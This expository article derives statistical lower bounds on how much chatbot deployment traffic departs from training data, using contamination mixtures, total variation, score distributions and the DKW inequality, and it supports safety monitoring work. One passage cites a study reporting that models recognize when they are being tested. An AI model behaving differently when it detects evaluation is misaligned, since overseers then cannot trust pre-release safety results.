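# Lower bounds on how far deployment data depart from training data, from contamination mixtures and score distributions

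## The question, the two samples and the score

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Each body of data comes from a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every set of possible inputs. If P is the training distribution and Q is the deployment distribution, there is shift whenever P and Q differ. Nobody can write down P or Q for data such as chatbot prompts. A developer has only a sample from each, perhaps a few thousand prompts kept out of the training set and a few thousand from last month's traffic.

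Two such samples are enough to derive a lower bound on the size of the shift. The method models the deployment data as a mixture in which an unknown fraction comes from some source other than P, and it produces a value that, with high probability, is no larger than this fraction. It requires a way to turn each prompt into a number, but no labels or description of the other source.

### Why a safety result may not carry over

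*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) points out that language models are trained on old web scrapes and then used on text that people often wrote after the training cutoff. In three popular training corpora, vocabulary, topics, syntax and meaning all shifted systematically over the years. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot queries. It builds 192 pairings in which the test prompts come from a later period, a different group of users or a different place than the training prompts. In each pairing, it compares a model trained on the mismatched prompts with one trained on prompts that match the test prompts. The mismatched model lost 73% of these head-to-head comparisons on average, though this loss rate doesn't measure how far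 accuracy fell.

A safety result such as "the model complies with 2% of harmful requests" is an average over the requests in the test. The average changes when the mix of requests changes, even if the model treats each kind of request as before. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives an example. Harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the evaluation prompts in total. After standard preference training, the models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of the prompts in these rare categories and 16.5% of those in the common ones.

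Formal guarantees have the same weakness. *Available Guardrails* (2026) certifies the precision of systems that answer only when they are confident enough, but its certificates hold only for the distribution that the certification data came from. In CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, requests outside the assistant's scope made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test data. When out-of-scope requests made up 30% of traffic, the precision of a policy tuned to the old mix fell to 0.753. The drop was steeper for a safety classifier in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a small entry in a shared task, which scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the shifted test set.

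Deployment can also put a familiar request into an unfamiliar setting. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the same harmful requests in plain chat and with access to tools such as wire transfers or patient records. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool setting, which a refusal rate from chat tests would have missed.

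*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests, which is common, to predict behavior in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, attributes the gap to test suites that are too narrow, prompts chosen because they are likely to cause failures, and models that recognize they are being tested. Models usually recognize a test because its inputs look different from ordinary traffic, so this recognition is itself a sign of shift.

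A shift in the data does not always harm performance, though. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) measured how the accuracy of a model for tabular data changed across a range of shifts. Accuracy fell by 83.5 percentage points on one dataset and by 1.5 on another. On a third, where the original data described men and the new data described women, it rose by 9.5 points. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reserves the term "harmful" for shifts that degrade performance too far. Showing that a shift is harmful requires labels or a substitute for them, and labels tend to arrive late in live safety systems. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that a classifier whose accuracy has slipped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until the labels arrive. The main reason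 to study the inputs and their scores is that they are available immediately.

### A test, an estimate and a bound

One can put three different questions to a pair of samples.

A two-sample test checks whether two distributions differ. It rejects the hypothesis P = Q when the samples would be too improbable under it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* trained a classifier to tell training prompts from benchmark prompts. Its AUC was 0.964 to 0.998 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.503 for two halves of the training data, so the distributions clearly differ. But Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, observe that two real samples rarely come from exactly the same distribution, so with enough data and a flexible enough classifier, a test will reject however small the difference is. Inouzhe (2026), in *Certifying Total-Variation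 Contamination by Betting on Trimmed Kernel Witnesses*, lists a training sample and the population on which a model will run among the cases where the two are known in advance to differ.

An estimate answers the question *How different are they?* with a best guess at the size of the difference. It may be too high or too low, and by itself it doesn't show which. This is acceptable for watching a trend, but awkward for someone who wants to tell a colleague or a regulator that the traffic has moved by at least a certain amount.

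*What difference can be guaranteed?* Here the right tool is a one-sided confidence bound. Let θ be the true size of the difference, L a number computed from the samples, and δ a small error probability such as 0.05. L is a valid lower bound if

Pr(L > θ) ≤ δ.

The probability is over random draws of the samples. If a developer repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh data and δ = 0.05, at most about one reported number in twenty would exceed θ. Any particular result, say L = 0.03, either exceeds θ or does not. As Michel and Näf remark, a procedure that always reports zero is valid by this definition, so a useful bound must also be well above zero.

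*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) makes the same distinction between a test and a bound for a different kind of contamination, in which benchmark questions leak into training data. Its test shows that leaked items are present, and its lower confidence bound gives a minimum for their share.

### From inputs to one score

Seegmiller and Preum note that natural language is high-dimensional and sparse and that no one knows its true distribution, so any measurement of shift has to use a proxy. Almost every prompt in a sample of 2,000 will be unique, so comparing how often each exact prompt occurs would be useless. The simplest proxy is a score, which is a function s, fixed in advance, that gives each input or output one number. Applying s to two samples of text produces two lists of numbers that can be sorted and compared.

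A harm classifier outputs such numbers directly. The model described in OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation returns a value between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, where a higher value means greater confidence that the content belongs to the category. It gave a still from a war film 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and less than 0.003 for every other category. The score s can be the value for one category or the largest of the thirteen values.

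A reward model rates responses, usually so that developers can train another model to earn higher ratings. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that the model being trained gradually produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from, and advises engineers to track the distribution of the scores. When outputs are scored, P and Q describe prompt-response pairs, so a change in the scores may come from the users or from the model. Only a comparison that holds the model fixed can isolate the users' contribution.

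An anomaly score measures how unusual an input is relative to a reference set. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built one in *Trust The Typical* from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. Three text encoders each turn a prompt into a point in space, and four quantities per encoder describe how that point lies among its neighbors in the reference set. A statistical model of these quantities, fitted to the safe prompts, then gives the prompt a score between 0 and 1.

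Whichever score a developer picks, the developer needs to use the same version of it for both samples. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and tells users that policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration. A developer who scored the training prompts in spring and the deployment prompts in autumn could mistake the effect of an upgrade for a difference between the prompts.

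The score need not be accurate. A classifier that mistakes chemistry homework for weapons advice makes the same mistake on both samples, so a rise in its scores still means that the inputs changed. However, a change in the inputs may not show up in the score. *AP-OOD* (2026) discusses a common anomaly score that averages the vectors representing a text's tokens and measures how far this average is from the averages in the training corpus. This score cannot separate two groups of texts that have the same averages, even if their tokens are very different.

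### Distribution functions and the distances between them

The cumulative distribution function of a score gives, for every value t, the probability that the score is at most t. We denote this function by F under P and by G under Q. Each rises from 0 to 1 as t increases and fully determines how the score is distributed under the corresponding distribution.

F and G are unknown, but we can estimate them from the samples. The empirical distribution function F_n(t) is the share of the n training scores that are at most t, and G_m(t) is the same share for the m deployment scores. Both are step functions. F_n rises by 1/n at each training score, or by more where several scores are tied.

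For the staircases to estimate F and G reliably, the draws within each sample should come from the same distribution and not influence one another, and the training sample should not influence the deployment sample. Three hundred copies of one jailbreak from one user are a poor substitute for three hundred separate draws. The sampling method also determines what Q is. Williams and colleagues drew user turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations but excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, among other things. Their results are therefore most representative of the remaining traffic.

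Suppose that five training prompts have the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and five deployment prompts the scores 0.15, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The staircases change only at these ten values:

| t | F₅(t) | G₅(t) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
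| 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution functions F and G, sup |F(t) − G(t)| over all t. For the two samples' empirical distribution functions, it is 0.6. The gap reaches this size at t = 0.30, because four of the five training scores are at or below that value but only one of the five deployment scores is.

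With only five scores in each sample, a gap of 0.6 is weak evidence that their distributions differ. If both samples came from one continuous distribution, all 252 ways of interleaving the two sets of scores would be equally likely, and 90 of them, about 36%, show a gap of 0.6 or more. All of them show a gap of at least 0.2. Chance alone therefore pushes the observed KS distance above zero, and a guaranteed lower bound has to allow for that. Leong uses the KS distance between recent and reference scores as a test, with an alarm threshold set by simulation. In a benchmark that mostly mixed harmful prompts into harmless traffic, the test detected 86.8% of the changes. An alarm means that the scores have changed, but it doesn't show whether the classifier has become less accurate.

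The KS distance considers only events of the form "the score is at most t". Total variation distance considers every event:

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. Imagine that all training inputs score 0.5, while half the deployment inputs score 0.1 and half 0.9. The event "the score is 0.5" has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The KS distance is only 0.5. Michel and Näf put the general relation as a chain of inequalities:

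TV(P, Q) ≥ TV between the two score distributions ≥ KS distance between F and G.

Every event about the score is also an event about the inputs, and "the score is at most t" is one kind of event about the score. Each restriction leaves fewer events to choose from, so the largest difference in probability between P and Q cannot grow. A score can therefore understate how far apart P and Q are but never overstate it, and a lower bound remains valid when it understates the distance.

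### A harm classifier and 12,000 prompts

The calculations use an invented case in which a developer has kept 10,000 prompts out of the training set and draws 2,000 prompts from deployment traffic. The same version of a harm classifier scores all of them. 500 of the held-out training prompts (5%) and 300 of the deployment prompts (15%) score above one threshold t. In the notation above, n = 10,000, m = 2,000, F_n(t) = 0.95 and G_m(t) = 0.85.

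If the deployment prompts had come from the training distribution, about 100 of the 2,000 would have scored above the threshold. The developer sees about 300. Some of the surplus may be chance, and the rest may come from new users, a coordinated attack or a news story that leads many people to ask about explosives. The scores alone are not enough to tell these causes apart. Prompts from a new source may also score low and blend in with the rest. The question is how much of the deployment traffic, at minimum, must come from outside the training distribution.

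## What the contamination fraction is and when data determine it

The mixture model of deployment data goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, who in 1964 studied measurements that mostly follow a normal distribution but occasionally contain gross errors. In his model, a fraction 1 − ε of the measurements comes from the normal distribution and a fraction ε from a completely unknown distribution. Huber took ε as given and sought to estimate the center of the normal part well, whatever the errors were. The ordinary average fails at this because a single extreme value can move it arbitrarily far. Huber's estimator treats small deviations from the center as the average does and limits the influence of large ones.

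Applied to deployment data, the model is

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where P is the training distribution, Q the deployment distribution, R an unknown distribution and ε the contamination fraction. To generate a deployment input, one tosses a coin that lands heads with probability ε, then draws from R on heads and from P on tails.

Machine-learning researchers still use the contamination model with an assumed ε. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, look for decisions that hold up whatever R is. When the loss has a maximum, the worst expected loss is (1 − ε) times the average loss under P plus ε times that maximum. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 2% of the prompts from P, and ε = 0.05. In the worst case, R contains only prompts that draw harmful responses, so the overall rate is 0.95 × 2% + 5% = 6.9%. Chen and colleagues assume that no deployment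 sample is available, so they treat ε as a tolerance level and select it by validation.

Given a deployment sample, one can instead try to estimate ε. *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing* (Patra and Sen, 2012) describes this problem in astronomy, where observers see a distant galaxy through the stars of the Milky Way. Physical models give the distribution of the foreground stars, and the unknowns are the distribution of the galaxy's stars and their share of the sample. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (Jain, White and colleagues, 2016) discusses a biological example, in which researchers have a list of confirmed enzymes and want to know the share of enzymes among unclassified proteins. Mixture proportion estimation is the general task of finding the weight of one distribution in a mixture, given a sample from that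 distribution and a sample from the mixture. A developer with training prompts and deployment prompts faces the same task.

### Many fractions fit the same data

Unfortunately, the equation does not determine ε. Suppose it holds for some ε and R. Take any larger weight ε′, up to 1, and let

R′ = [εR + (ε′ − ε)P] / ε′.

R′ is a mixture of R and P, so it is a legitimate probability distribution. Substituting it gives

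(1 − ε′)P + ε′R′ = (1 − ε′)P + εR + (ε′ − ε)P = (1 − ε)P + εR = Q.

The larger weight ε′ fits Q equally well, because some traffic from P can be counted as traffic from the other source. If attackers who send only jailbreaks produce 10% of the prompts, the same Q also arises when 20% of the prompts come from a source that sends jailbreaks half the time and ordinary prompts the other half. At ε′ = 1, R′ equals Q, which treats all of the deployment traffic as coming from a new source that resembles the old one.

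Larger samples don't help, because even someone who knew P and Q perfectly could not exclude a weight of 1, as Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) point out in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*. Jain and colleagues prove that the valid weights fill a whole interval. They also note that the likelihood is flat across this interval, so fitting the mixture by maximum likelihood gives no reason to prefer one valid weight to another.

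### The smallest fraction that works

Since 1 is always a valid weight, only the lower end of the interval is informative. Patra and Sen redefine the unknown proportion as this lower end, as do Blanchard and colleagues. It is written ε_min here and is the smallest share of deployment traffic that can come from outside P if the mixture equation holds.

A short argument gives its value. For a candidate ε above zero, solve the equation for the unknown distribution:

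R = [Q − (1 − ε)P] / ε.

The total probability of R is 1 whatever ε is, so the only thing that can go wrong is a negative probability. A candidate ε is therefore valid exactly when Q(A) ≥ (1 − ε)P(A) for every event A. Where P(A) is above zero, we can divide by it and get ε ≥ 1 − Q(A)/P(A). The smallest ε that meets all these conditions at once is

ε_min = sup [1 − Q(A)/P(A)] over all events A with P(A) > 0

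= 1 − ess inf dQ/dP.

Here dQ/dP is the density ratio, which is how many times as common an input is in deployment as in training. Its essential infimum is its smallest value, ignoring any set of inputs that has probability zero under P. If P = Q, the ratio is 1 everywhere and ε_min = 0.

The same quantity appears in several fields. Chen and colleagues prove that Huber's set of mixtures with weight ε contains exactly those distributions Q for which the relative shortfall [P(A) − Q(A)]/P(A) is at most ε for every event A. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) note that Markov chain researchers call the largest such shortfall the separation distance, and that it is not symmetric, so exchanging P and Q generally changes its value.

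ε_min depends on which events are rarer in deployment than in training. An event that is half as common in deployment forces ε_min to be at least 0.5, because if P supplied more than half the traffic, it would also supply more of that event than the traffic contains. An event that is twice as common in deployment contributes 1 − 2 = −1, which does not constrain ε_min.

For the harm classifier, 5% of the training prompts and 15% of the deployment prompts scored above the threshold. Suppose these shares are exact probabilities. The high scores, which worry the developer, give 1 − 0.15/0.05 = −2, which is not a useful bound because a fraction is never negative. The low scores fell from 95% to 85% and give 1 − 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.105, so at least 10.5% of the traffic must come from outside P. This is slightly more than the rise of 10 percentage points in high scores because, if P supplies only 89.5%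 of the traffic, it also supplies fewer of the high-scoring prompts, and R must supply the rest. A bound computed from samples must also subtract an allowance for sampling error.

### When the smallest fraction is the true one

Where traffic came from is often a matter of fact that account records could in principle settle. Suppose half of an assistant's training prompts are about code and half are about recipes. The company then admits new customers, who send 20% of the deployment traffic. A fifth of their prompts are about code and the rest are about recipes, but within each topic their prompts look just like everyone else's.

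The true weight is ε = 0.20. Code makes up 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44% of all traffic, down from 50%, so ε_min = 1 − 0.44/0.50 = 0.12. The traffic would look the same if newcomers made up just 12% of it and asked only about recipes.

To see where the missing 8 points went, divide the mixture equation by P:

dQ/dP = (1 − ε) + ε · dR/dP.

Let κ be the essential infimum of dR/dP, which is the largest share of P that R contains. Taking the smallest value on both sides and subtracting from 1 gives

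ε_min = ε(1 − κ).

Patra and Sen prove this formula for distributions with densities. In the example, code is 0.4 times as common among the newcomers' prompts as in training, so κ = 0.4 and ε_min = 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12.

R is *irreducible* with respect to P if κ = 0, meaning that no part of R is a copy of P. In their 2010 paper on novelty detection, Blanchard and colleagues call such an R a "proper novelty distribution". If R is irreducible, ε_min is the true weight.

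Irreducibility holds whenever some kind of training input never comes from R, as when R consists of attackers who send only jailbreaks and never ask for a recipe. It can also hold when P and R cover the same range. For two normal distributions with different means and the same variance, for example, the ratio of their densities falls to zero in one tail. But irreducibility fails easily. If P is the standard normal distribution, N(0,1), and R has the same mean but twice the standard deviation, the ratio of R's density to P's is smallest at zero, where it equals 1/2. Then κ = 1/2, and ε_min is only half the true weight. Moving the means apart quickly brings ε_min closer to the true weight, since κ falls to about 0.11 with R centered at 3 and below 0.01 with R centered at 5.

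### What to do when irreducibility fails

Wei and Varshney (2014), in *Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing Under Contaminated Likelihoods*, call irreducibility restrictive and doubt that real distributions tend to satisfy it. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, give cases in which it fails. A laboratory can record the energies of the gamma rays that a cesium-137 source emits, but in the field, background radiation covers all of those energies too, so no single reading is certain to come from the source. In marketing, researchers have data on past buyers and want the share of buyers in a new population, but no combination of traits such as age and income makes a purchase certain. Underreported health conditions raise the same problem. In all three cases, no observation can be assigned to the known component with near certainty.

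By this criterion, irreducibility is plausible for a narrow attack but doubtful for a new population of ordinary users, who will ask about almost everything that earlier users asked about. When irreducibility fails, standard methods of mixture proportion estimation converge to ε_min and understate the true weight, however large the samples.

This failure does not invalidate a lower bound. Blanchard and colleagues observe that ε_min never exceeds the true weight, so any number safely below ε_min is also safely below the true weight. Irreducibility is required to report that about 3% of the traffic came from elsewhere, but not to report that at least 3% did.

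Recovering the true weight requires a further assumption, such as a restriction on the shape of R. *Parameter recovery in two-component contamination mixtures* (2016) proves that the weight is unique if R is a copy of P shifted by an unknown amount. *An Overview of Semiparametric Extensions of Finite Mixture Models* (2018) cites a result showing that a weaker restriction can also suffice, namely that the unknown component is symmetric about its center and has a finite third moment. These conditions suit measurement errors better than text. There is no obvious reason for the harm scores of jailbreaks to be symmetric or to be a shifted copy of the scores of ordinary prompts.

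Zhu and colleagues instead use partial knowledge of where observations came from. In the example of code and recipes, suppose account records show that old customers sent 40/44, or about 91%, of the deployment prompts about code. Code is 0.88 times as common in deployment as in training. The product of these two numbers is 0.80, the true weight of P, so ε = 0.20. In general, the method needs an upper bound on the probability that an observation came from the known component. It keeps each observation from the mixture with probability equal to that bound, runs an existing estimator on the remaining observations, and multiplies the result by the share kept. If the bound is correct but loose, the estimate may still be biased, but in large samples the bias is no worse than that of the existing estimator alone.

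Wei and Varshney work with a range of contamination weights instead of trying to find one. Their motivating problem is predicting which employees will resign, where a sample of current staff is contaminated because it includes some who are about to leave. They map all the weights that the observed distributions allow, narrow the range with outside knowledge such as past resignation rates, and choose the decision rule whose worst-case loss over the remaining range is lowest. This seems more honest than settling on one weight when the outside knowledge is rough.

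### How total variation differs

Total variation distance also has a reading as a contamination level, which Inouzhe uses. Suppose that both distributions consist of a common core C and a remainder of their own:

P = (1 − α)C + αP₀ and Q = (1 − α)C + αQ₀.

The smallest α for which this is possible is TV(P, Q). Here we can remove mass from P as well as from Q. The mixture model is stricter, because Q has to contain all of P, at reduced weight but in its original proportions. If some kind of training input has become rare in deployment, under total variation we can discard it from P by counting its share toward α. Under the mixture model we can't, so the weight on all of P has to fall until P supplies no more of that input than the traffic contains.

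It follows that total variation can never be the larger of the two quantities. For any valid ε and R, and any event A,

P(A) − Q(A) = P(A) − (1 − ε)P(A) − εR(A) = ε[P(A) − R(A)].

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so |P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ ε for every A, and hence TV(P, Q) ≤ ε. This is true of every valid weight, including the smallest, which gives

TV(P, Q) ≤ ε_min ≤ ε.

Total variation and ε_min are equal when R and P have no inputs in common, because some event then has probability 1 under P and 0 under R. In the example of code and recipes, total variation is 0.06 and ε_min is 0.12. They differ because total variation uses the difference P(A) − Q(A), while ε_min divides this difference by P(A), so a small drop in a rare event's probability from P to Q can make ε_min large.

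### Two hard cases

Normal distributions show most clearly how far apart the two can be. Let P = N(0,1) and Q = N(1,1), so that deployment scores are shifted upward by one standard deviation. For each t, the table gives the probability of a score at or below t under each distribution, the difference between these probabilities, and the resulting lower bound on ε_min.

| t | P(score ≤ t) | Q(score ≤ t) | Difference | 1 − Q/P |
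|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6915 | 0.3085 | 0.383 | 0.554 |
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.1587 | 0.341 | 0.683 |
| −1 | 0.1587 | 0.0228 | 0.136 | 0.857 |
| −2 | 0.0228 | 0.0013 | 0.021 | 0.941 |
| −3 | 0.0013 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.977 |

The difference peaks at t = 0.5, halfway between the means, where it equals the total variation distance, about 0.383. The last column keeps rising as t falls. The density ratio of Q to P is exp(t − 1/2), which approaches zero as t decreases, so ε_min = 1. Q cannot be a mixture that includes P with positive weight, because even a small weight on P would produce more very low scores than Q has.

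ε_min is 1 whatever the size of the shift. If the mean moves by only 0.01, total variation is about 0.004, which few people would care about. The result depends entirely on extreme inputs. About 13 of 10,000 training scores would fall below −3, and no finite sample extends far enough into the tail to show that ε_min is exactly 1.

A change in the mix of users has an effect similar to the normal case, but without any tails. Suppose groups A and B each send half of the training prompts, but A sends 90% of the deployment prompts and B sends 10%. Each group's distribution of prompts stays the same, and the two groups' prompts don't overlap. The density ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for B. Total variation is 0.4, and ε_min = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

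We can split the deployment traffic into 20% from the old half-and-half mix, which accounts for all of B's prompts, and 80% from a source that consists of group A alone. So 80% of the traffic counts as contamination, even though every kind of prompt in it also appeared in training.

Some variations, again for groups whose prompts don't overlap, show how little the number has to do with novelty:

| Change from training to deployment | Total variation | ε_min |
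|---|---|---|
| 5% of traffic comes from a source unlike anything in training | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Two groups move from 50/50 to 90/10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Two groups move from 90/10 to 50/50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| A group that sent 1% of the training prompts disappears | 0.01 | 1.00 |

ε_min is smallest in the only row where anything new appears, and largest in the row where a small group of users leaves and the other 99% behave exactly as before.

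ε_min also does not measure harm. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 1% of group A's prompts and 5% of group B's, and the training data contain equal shares of both groups. The overall rate at that 50/50 mix is 3%. Shifting to 90/10 lowers it to 1.4%, and shifting to 10/90 raises it to 4.6%, but ε_min is 0.8 for both shifts. The term "contamination" comes from Huber's work on gross errors and is misleading here. ε_min is the smallest share of deployment traffic that cannot be explained as draws from the training distribution P. This matters to anyone relying on a test result from P, because the result carries over unchanged only to the part of the traffic that such draws can explain.

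### What is lost in passing to a score

So far P and Q have been distributions of whole inputs. A developer sees them through a score s, with cumulative distribution functions F under P, G under Q and H under R. If a fraction ε of the inputs comes from R, then the same fraction of the scores comes from inputs drawn from R, so

G(t) = (1 − ε)F(t) + εH(t) for every t.

Any weight that is valid for the inputs is therefore valid for the scores. The scores may also allow smaller weights, because different inputs can share a score, which hides the differences between them. Jain and colleagues prove that applying any function to the data either lowers the smallest valid weight or leaves it unchanged. So a lower bound on ε_min for the scores is also a lower bound on ε_min for the inputs and on the true weight.

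If a harm classifier gives the prompts of groups A and B the same distribution of scores, F and G are identical, and ε_min drops from 0.8 for the inputs to 0 for the scores. Suppose instead that the classifier rates 20% of A's prompts and 60% of B's as high, and that the developer records only "high" or "low". The share of high scores then falls from 40% in training to 24% in deployment, so ε_min for the scores is 1 − 0.24/0.40 = 0.4, half its value for the inputs.

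A score can also destroy irreducibility. If attackers send only jailbreaks and never recipes, ε_min computed on the inputs equals the attackers' share of the traffic, say 0.10. But some well-disguised jailbreaks score as low as recipes. If jailbreaks are still 0.3 times as common as training prompts in the score range where they are relatively scarcest, then κ for the scores is 0.3, and ε_min falls to 0.10 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07.

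Patra and Sen show that a continuous, increasing rescaling of the score does not change the smallest weight, so that weight is the same whether a classifier reports probabilities or log-odds. Rounding the scores to one decimal place can change the smallest weight, because it merges distinct values.

A classifier trained to tell training inputs from deployment inputs can also provide a score that preserves all of ε_min. The score is its estimated probability that an input belongs to the training sample. Jain and colleagues prove that for an ideal classifier, this probability is 1/(1 + c · dQ/dP), where c is the size of the deployment sample divided by the size of the training sample. Each value of the density ratio gives a different score, so the inputs with the smallest ratio, which determines ε_min, remain separate from all others. A harm classifier is designed for a different purpose, and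 its scores will usually preserve less of ε_min.

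## The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality and what it asks of the samples

A developer never sees F or G, only the staircases F_n and G_m, and by chance a staircase can lie well above or below the true curve. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far. For n independent scores with cumulative distribution function F, and any λ > 0,

Pr( sup |F_n(t) − F(t)| > λ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nλ²),

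where the supremum is over all thresholds t. The left side is the probability that the staircase strays more than λ from F anywhere. The bound holds at every sample size, and one can compute it without knowing anything about F.

Statisticians have known since 1933 that F_n converges to F, and Kolmogorov found that same year the distribution that the largest gap between them approaches as n grows. But neither result gives the n needed for a given accuracy. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956), in *Asymptotic Minimax Character of the Sample Distribution Function*, proved a bound for every n, but left the constant in front of the exponential unspecified, so nobody could compute a number from it. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, showed that the constant can be 2 but no smaller. Massart's proof is long and technical. Reeve (2024) gave a much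 shorter one in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, and Le Boudec (2026) simplified the argument further in *An Elementary Proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart Inequality*.

Kolmogorov's limit shows how little slack remains. In large samples from a continuous distribution, the probability on the left is

2[exp(−2nλ²) − exp(−8nλ²) + exp(−18nλ²) − …],

and the DKW bound is the first term. At the λ for which the bound equals 0.05, all the other terms together change the total by less than 0.000001.

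There is also a one-sided form, for the probability that F_n is too high somewhere:

Pr( sup [F_n(t) − F(t)] > λ ) ≤ exp(−2nλ²).

The same bound holds for F_n being too low. Massart proved the one-sided form on the condition that the right side is at most 1/2, and Reeve removed that condition. The condition never restricted confidence bounds in practice, because they aren't reported with error probabilities above 1/2.

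### One band for every threshold

For a single threshold t chosen in advance, F_n(t) is the share of successes in n independent yes-or-no trials, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound 2 exp(−2nλ²). DKW gives exactly the same bound for all thresholds at once, so covering every threshold doesn't seem to weaken the bound.

This is possible because the errors at neighboring thresholds are nearly the same. F_n(0.51) differs from F_n(0.50) only by the scores in between, so if one is too high, the other almost certainly is too. Hoeffding's bound is also loose for a single threshold. Even at the median, where chance errors are largest, a band with a nominal 5% error probability misses the true value only about 0.7% of the time, which leaves most of the 5% for misses at other thresholds. With 10,000 scores and a total error probability of 0.05, applying Hoeffding's bound separately to 1,000 thresholds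 and adding up the error probabilities gives a half-width of 0.023, compared with 0.014 for DKW.

The developer can therefore plot both empirical distribution functions and choose the threshold with the most informative gap, without correcting for the search. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same property to estimate the behavior of random systems by simulation. It uses a single band to derive bounds on quantiles and on the average of the worst outcomes that all hold simultaneously at the original error probability.

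The shape of F doesn't matter either. We can produce each score by drawing a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking the smallest t for which F(t) ≥ U. MIT's *Empirical Distribution Functions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov Tests, and the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Test* (2012) shows that these scores have the distribution F, and that the error of F_n at t equals the error of the uniform numbers' empirical distribution function at F(t). If F is continuous, F(t) passes through every value between 0 and 1, so the largest error has the same distribution for every continuous F.

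If F has jumps, F(t) skips some values between 0 and 1. When a classifier grades prompts from 1 to 5, F(t) takes only four values strictly between 0 and 1, and errors can occur only at those four. The largest error over four points can't exceed the largest over the whole interval, so the inequality still holds for discrete scores, but it is conservative.

### How wide the band is

Setting 2 exp(−2nλ²) equal to δ and solving for λ gives the half-width, or radius, of a band around F_n that contains all of F with probability at least 1 − δ:

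λ = sqrt( log(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where log is the natural logarithm. With two samples, each band can have half of the error probability. The chance that at least one of them misses is then at most δ/2 + δ/2 = δ, and each radius becomes

r_n = sqrt( log(4/δ) / (2n) ).

The table gives the radii for δ = 0.05.

| Sample size | One sample, one-sided | One sample, two-sided | Two samples sharing δ (r_n) |
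|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| 2,000 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 100,000 | 0.0039 | 0.0043 | 0.0047 |

A band one-tenth as wide takes a hundred times as many scores. Extra certainty takes far fewer additional scores. With 10,000 scores, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 increases the radius of the one-sample band only from 0.014 to 0.019. The radius is the same at every threshold, which makes the band needlessly wide in the tails.

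In the harm classifier example, 95% of 10,000 training prompts and 85% of 2,000 deployment prompts scored at or below t. With total error probability 0.05, F(t) is at least 0.95 − 0.015 = 0.935 and G(t) is at most 0.85 + 0.033 = 0.883. The two ranges don't overlap, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the surplus of high scores.

A direct inequality for the gap between two samples can give a tighter bound than two separate bands. The classical two-sample inequalities apply only when F = G, so they can test that hypothesis but can't bound how far apart F and G are. Underwood and Paillusson (2024), in *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions*, remove this restriction. The observed KS distance differs from the true one by at most the sum of the two samples' errors, and they bound that sum directly. For two samples of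 10,000 and δ = 0.05, their inequality gives a total error of at most about 0.023, compared with 0.030 for two bands. This improvement requires the two samples to be independent of each other, but the two-band argument doesn't need this. The inequality also applies only to the KS distance, whereas ε_min depends on the ratio G/F, which is easier to bound with separate limits on F and G.

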